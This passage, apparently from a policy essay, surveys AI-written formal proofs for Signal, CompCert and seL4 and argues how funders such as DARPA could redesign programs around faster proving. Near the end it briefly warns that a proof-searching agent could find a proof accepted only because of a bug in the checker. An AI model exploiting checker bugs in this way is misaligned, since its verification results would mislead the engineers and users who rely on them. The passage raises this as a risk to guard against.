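Google DeepMind's agents started from existing software that had no such proof. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs about the machine code that sets up and protects one-to-one chats in Signal, an encrypted messaging app whose protocol several other apps also use. The proofs show, for example, that past messages stay secret if a key leaks later, and that a phone becomes secure again after an attacker briefly compromises it. They run to about 6.5 million lines of Lean.

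The project took four weeks. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes DeepMind as saying that human experts reviewed every specification. The agents then picked out about 1 percent of the code for people to look at again, which is still some 65,000 lines, more than the whole first version of CompCert. The result also depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, over twice the length of seL4's C code, and Lean can't check that these are accurate.

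The team tested its specifications by putting two long-fixed bugs back into the code. The agents proved that both buggy versions were insecure. This is good evidence that the specifications aren't empty, although two bugs can't show that they are complete.

VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists what the proofs don't cover, including group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side channels. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) adds that the agents analysed a small test program containing only part of the library's code. Google gives no price but calls the method computationally demanding.

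DeepMind's agents connected security theorems about Signal's handshake to real machine code, a step that Project Everest never completed for its TLS handshake. The comparison is imperfect because the protocols differ and DeepMind built partly on earlier proofs.

Other projects have covered more software or recorded their costs. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work also exposed bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

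*Djinnlang* (2026) describes a system in which people write only the specification. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote and proved three small programs for about $360. One of them, which had an 81-line specification, took six hours and accounted for $236 of the total. GPT-6 Astra wrote much shorter proofs for the same programs, so the length of an AI-written proof is a poor guide to how much it proves.

### Why software is harder to specify than mathematics

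According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, AI has also proved famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, for which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Claude posted a Lean proof. That hypothesis can be stated in one sentence, has stayed the same since 1859, and means the same thing to every mathematician. A software specification can run to thousands of lines, changes whenever the product does, and can describe the wrong behavior.

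Stating a theorem correctly is difficult even in mathematics. *Turing Agent* (Hu, 2026) tested agents on research problems in theoretical computer science, and they produced a faithful formal version in only 57 to 62 percent of cases. The agents used open-weight models, and stronger models may do better. But an engineer who asks an agent for a specification may not notice if it is unfaithful, because the proof will still pass.

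A specification can also leave out something that users need. The cheap way of producing *Djinnlang*'s programs gave verified code that ran 300 to 400 times slower than it should, and two of the programs could not finish their test workloads in a reasonable time. The specification covered the programs' answers but not their running time. The first Lean version of CompCert had the same problem and needed a separate round of work before it was fast enough to test.

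Such omissions are more dangerous in security software. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, supervised an agent that wrote 77,700 lines of cryptographic and network code in SPARK. The verification tool proved 49,280 conditions, and supervision cost one-twentieth to one-fortieth as much as verifying the code by hand. The proofs still did not catch several critical defects.

### What AI does to each of the four clocks

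Central proofs have probably sped up the most. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) used AI to prove one pass of a verified compiler correct in about 96 hours. A similar proof had taken months by hand. Paraskevopoulou guided the work but didn't log how many hours that took, so the saving in human labour is unclear.

Progress extends beyond Lean and Rocq to Isabelle, the proof assistant used to verify seL4. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes using Claude to formalise a result in financial mathematics in Isabelle. Claude wrote over 100,000 lines in three weeks, half the length of the original seL4 proof, mostly in response to encouragement to keep going. Traytel knew little about the subject and couldn't have supplied the mathematics.

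The evidence for operating-system kernels is weaker. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that an AI system proved up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in a test set taken from seL4. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that a smaller model, which can run on local computers, proved 51.67 percent of 660 important seL4 theorems. Both results date from early 2026, so current models would probably do better. But people had already found the invariants and broken the argument into these theorems, and a kernel proof is of limited use until every theorem is proved. None of the AI projects described here verified a new kernel.

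Extending CompCert has become much faster. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to make compiled programs run faster while preserving the compiler's correctness theorem. It designed three new optimization passes and proved them correct with no further human input. On the smaller test programs, the resulting code took 11.7 percent less time to run than code from the original CompCert. However, the modified compiler took about twice as long to run, and the agent had tuned its changes on the same programs used to measure the speedup.

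CompCert's separate passes suit this kind of work. Extensions to the more tightly connected seL4 still take years. Proofcraft (2026) reports that it completed the 64-bit Arm proofs of functional correctness in April 2024, integrity in April 2025 and confidentiality in August 2026. The announcement of the last proof doesn't mention AI, so it may be weak evidence of what agents could do with a kernel, but it shows that the new methods hadn't yet made such work quick for the people who know seL4 best.

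The CompCert port is encouraging for maintenance because changing the proof assistant is about the largest repair a proof can need. Agents can also update proofs to handle smaller changes. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), people decided the specifications for parts of a compression library. Over 1,595 sessions, agents then wrote the proofs and updated them whenever people approved a revision.

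According to Tweag (2026), this helps because an engineer who changes a program often has to open another file and add a small lemma before the main proof will work again, and an AI agent can do that unprompted. Still, Li (2025), in *Agent-Based Automated Proof Engineering in Real Formal Libraries*, found that the usual tests of AI provers largely ignored maintenance. The newer projects are too young to show how much work it takes to maintain an AI-written proof over five or ten years. Perhaps only another AI system will be able to repair a proof of 6.5 million lines. That would matter less if any capable model can make the repair, since Lean checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it.

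A new proof assistant still needs years of use before people trust it, but moving to a better one has become easier. A team stuck with proofs in an outdated system, as Everest's was, could now try what Wang and colleagues did. The choice of tool also seems to affect how well AI performs. Given the same 24 hours in Rocq, GPT-6 Astra proved no new passes and cut running time by only 2.3 percent. There was only one attempt in each system, so the difference could be partly luck.

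### What stays slow

Suppose, for illustration, that a project needs 12 months to agree on a specification, 24 to write the proof, and 24 to certify and buy the product. Even if AI could write the proof instantly, the other steps would still take 36 months.

| Stage | By hand | With proofs ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the specification | 12 months | 12 months |
| Write the proof | 24 months | 2.4 months |
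| Certify and buy | 24 months | 24 months |
| Total | 60 months | 38.4 months |

Cutting the proof time by 90 percent shortens the project by only 36 percent. An instant proof would save just another 2.4 months.

Agreeing on a specification is slow partly because people have to decide what they want. An AI assistant can draft options and point out contradictions, but it can't decide how much risk an air force or a hospital should accept. In the liblzma project, AI agents wrote all the proofs, but people kept the final say over every model and specification.

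Models of hardware need checking against real chips. DeepMind and Anthropic both verified compiled code, which removes the need to trust the compiler but makes the result depend more directly on the processor model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an AI-assisted proof about a complete program running on Linux, and notes that the common x86 processors are much harder to model than RISC-V ones. An agent can write a processor model from a manual, but if the manual is wrong or omits timing, as Arm's now does, the agent has no better source.

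Writing proofs faster does not by itself speed up certification or procurement. Because military budgets have a two-year lead time, a proof finished in six weeks could go without a buyer for far longer than that. AI might help prepare the documents that certifiers require, but the certifiers would still have to agree to accept a proof in place of tests.

Trust in the checker matters more as proofs get longer. The people who wrote seL4's proofs understood the argument, so they might have noticed if Isabelle had accepted nonsense, but nobody will read 180 million lines of proof. An agent that tries thousands of routes to a proof could also find one that is accepted only because of a bug in the checker. Wang and colleagues searched 75,348 declarations for hidden assumptions and found only Lean's three standard axioms. Users of their compiler must still trust Lean's checker and compiler, as well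 as an unverified link to the parts of CompCert that the team reused. Running a second, independently written checker would reduce the risk from checker bugs with little extra effort.

### When the program is slower than the technology

The agents' speed creates the opposite mismatch, because a plan fixed for three years is too slow for them. The CompCert port took six weeks, so a 36-month program could fit 26 such projects one after another. Even in those six weeks, the team switched to a newer model.

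DARPA's main program on AI and mathematical proof is Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath). Its call for proposals, *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025), sets a single 36-month period, with a planned start in January 2026 and evaluations every six months. Evaluators remove one or more lemmas, the smaller results that support a theorem, from a textbook or research paper. The AI system has to work out what is missing, state it formally, prove it and explain the proof in ordinary language. DARPA's goal is for the system to succeed on 90 percent of problems, a hundred times faster than a graduate student working by hand.

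In its March 2025 call, DARPA described existing AI work as aimed at the level of the International Math Olympiad, a competition for school students, and called translating ordinary mathematics into Lean "exceedingly difficult". Teams had to submit proposals by July 2025, months before the models that F★'s developers credit with making AI proof practical. DARPA asked evaluators to address three areas of mathematics and gave as its number theory example the Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped to prove during the program's first year.

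Proving one famous theorem does not show that a model has met DARPA's targets, because it does not test whether the model can find the missing lemma in nine papers out of ten, or how fast it works. Hu's success rate of about 60 percent on a related task is well short of the 90 percent target. But a team that had planned to spend three years reaching a professional level in number theory now has to explain what it adds to a model that anyone can rent.

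The expMath teams may well be able to adapt to newer AI models. UCLA (2026) reports a $5 million contract for a group that includes the mathematician Terence Tao, and nothing prevents such a group from using those models. Even after the race to prove theorems ends, DARPA could still be interested in lemmas that people can understand and reuse. The program's evaluation methods could also be useful even if its own AI systems are not.

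DARPA's newer program in this area, *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC)* (2026), is about the same length. It is due to run for 34 months from September 2026, with a 16-month first phase. It concerns the mathematics of how AI agents communicate, so better provers may not affect it directly, but the agents it studies will change as fast as the provers.

Other funders face the same risk, as ARIA's cancelled machine-learning award showed. In June 2026, Lean FRO (2026) presented Signal Shot, a public "moonshot" to verify the Signal protocol and its code. Five months later, DeepMind had proved much of the core. Signal Shot still has work to do on the parts DeepMind left out, but this may not be the work its organisers expected.

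### Designing programs around faster proofs

Three changes to program design seem to follow, although each is an inference from a handful of recent projects.

AI-written proofs could make phases shorter. HACMS had 18 months between deliveries because its teams had to build and fly vehicles, but a team proving software with AI could deliver every two or three months, as ARIA now plans. The manager could then drop work that a new AI model has made pointless. However, the quickest projects began with designs that people had already studied for years. A team that has to agree on a new specification with a reluctant user may have nothing to show after eight weeks, and frequent deadlines would push it towards properties that are easier to prove. Shorter phases also save little time if each needs a new competition. DARPA allowed ten months between publishing the expMath call and starting the research.

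The graduate student in expMath's target will be no faster in 2028 than in 2025, so the target gets easier to meet every time a company releases a better model. DARPA could instead raise the target as AI improves, by comparing each team with the best general model available on the day of the test and paying for what that model cannot do. But researchers could then do excellent work and fail because of a model released the week before. The program would also be harder to judge, since a manager can use a moving target to excuse poor results. Publishing the rule in advance would address the problem of excuses, but researchers could still fail because of a late release.

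Programs could also reserve money for specifications and upkeep. If agents write the proofs, more of the budget can pay for engineers and users to review what the proofs establish, and for tests of hardware models. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly recommends that, in mathematics, subject experts guide both the building and maintenance of formal libraries.

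The argument against reserving money is that AI may soon make it unnecessary. If a repair costs a few hundred dollars, any company that values a proof can pay for it, and DARPA would be subsidising proofs that nobody uses. AI may also get better at writing specifications, but these took more effort than the proofs even when the agents had CompCert's originals to copy, so for now the argument is stronger for upkeep. A manager could commit the specification money at the start and decide about upkeep in the final year, when the cost of AI repairs should be clearer.
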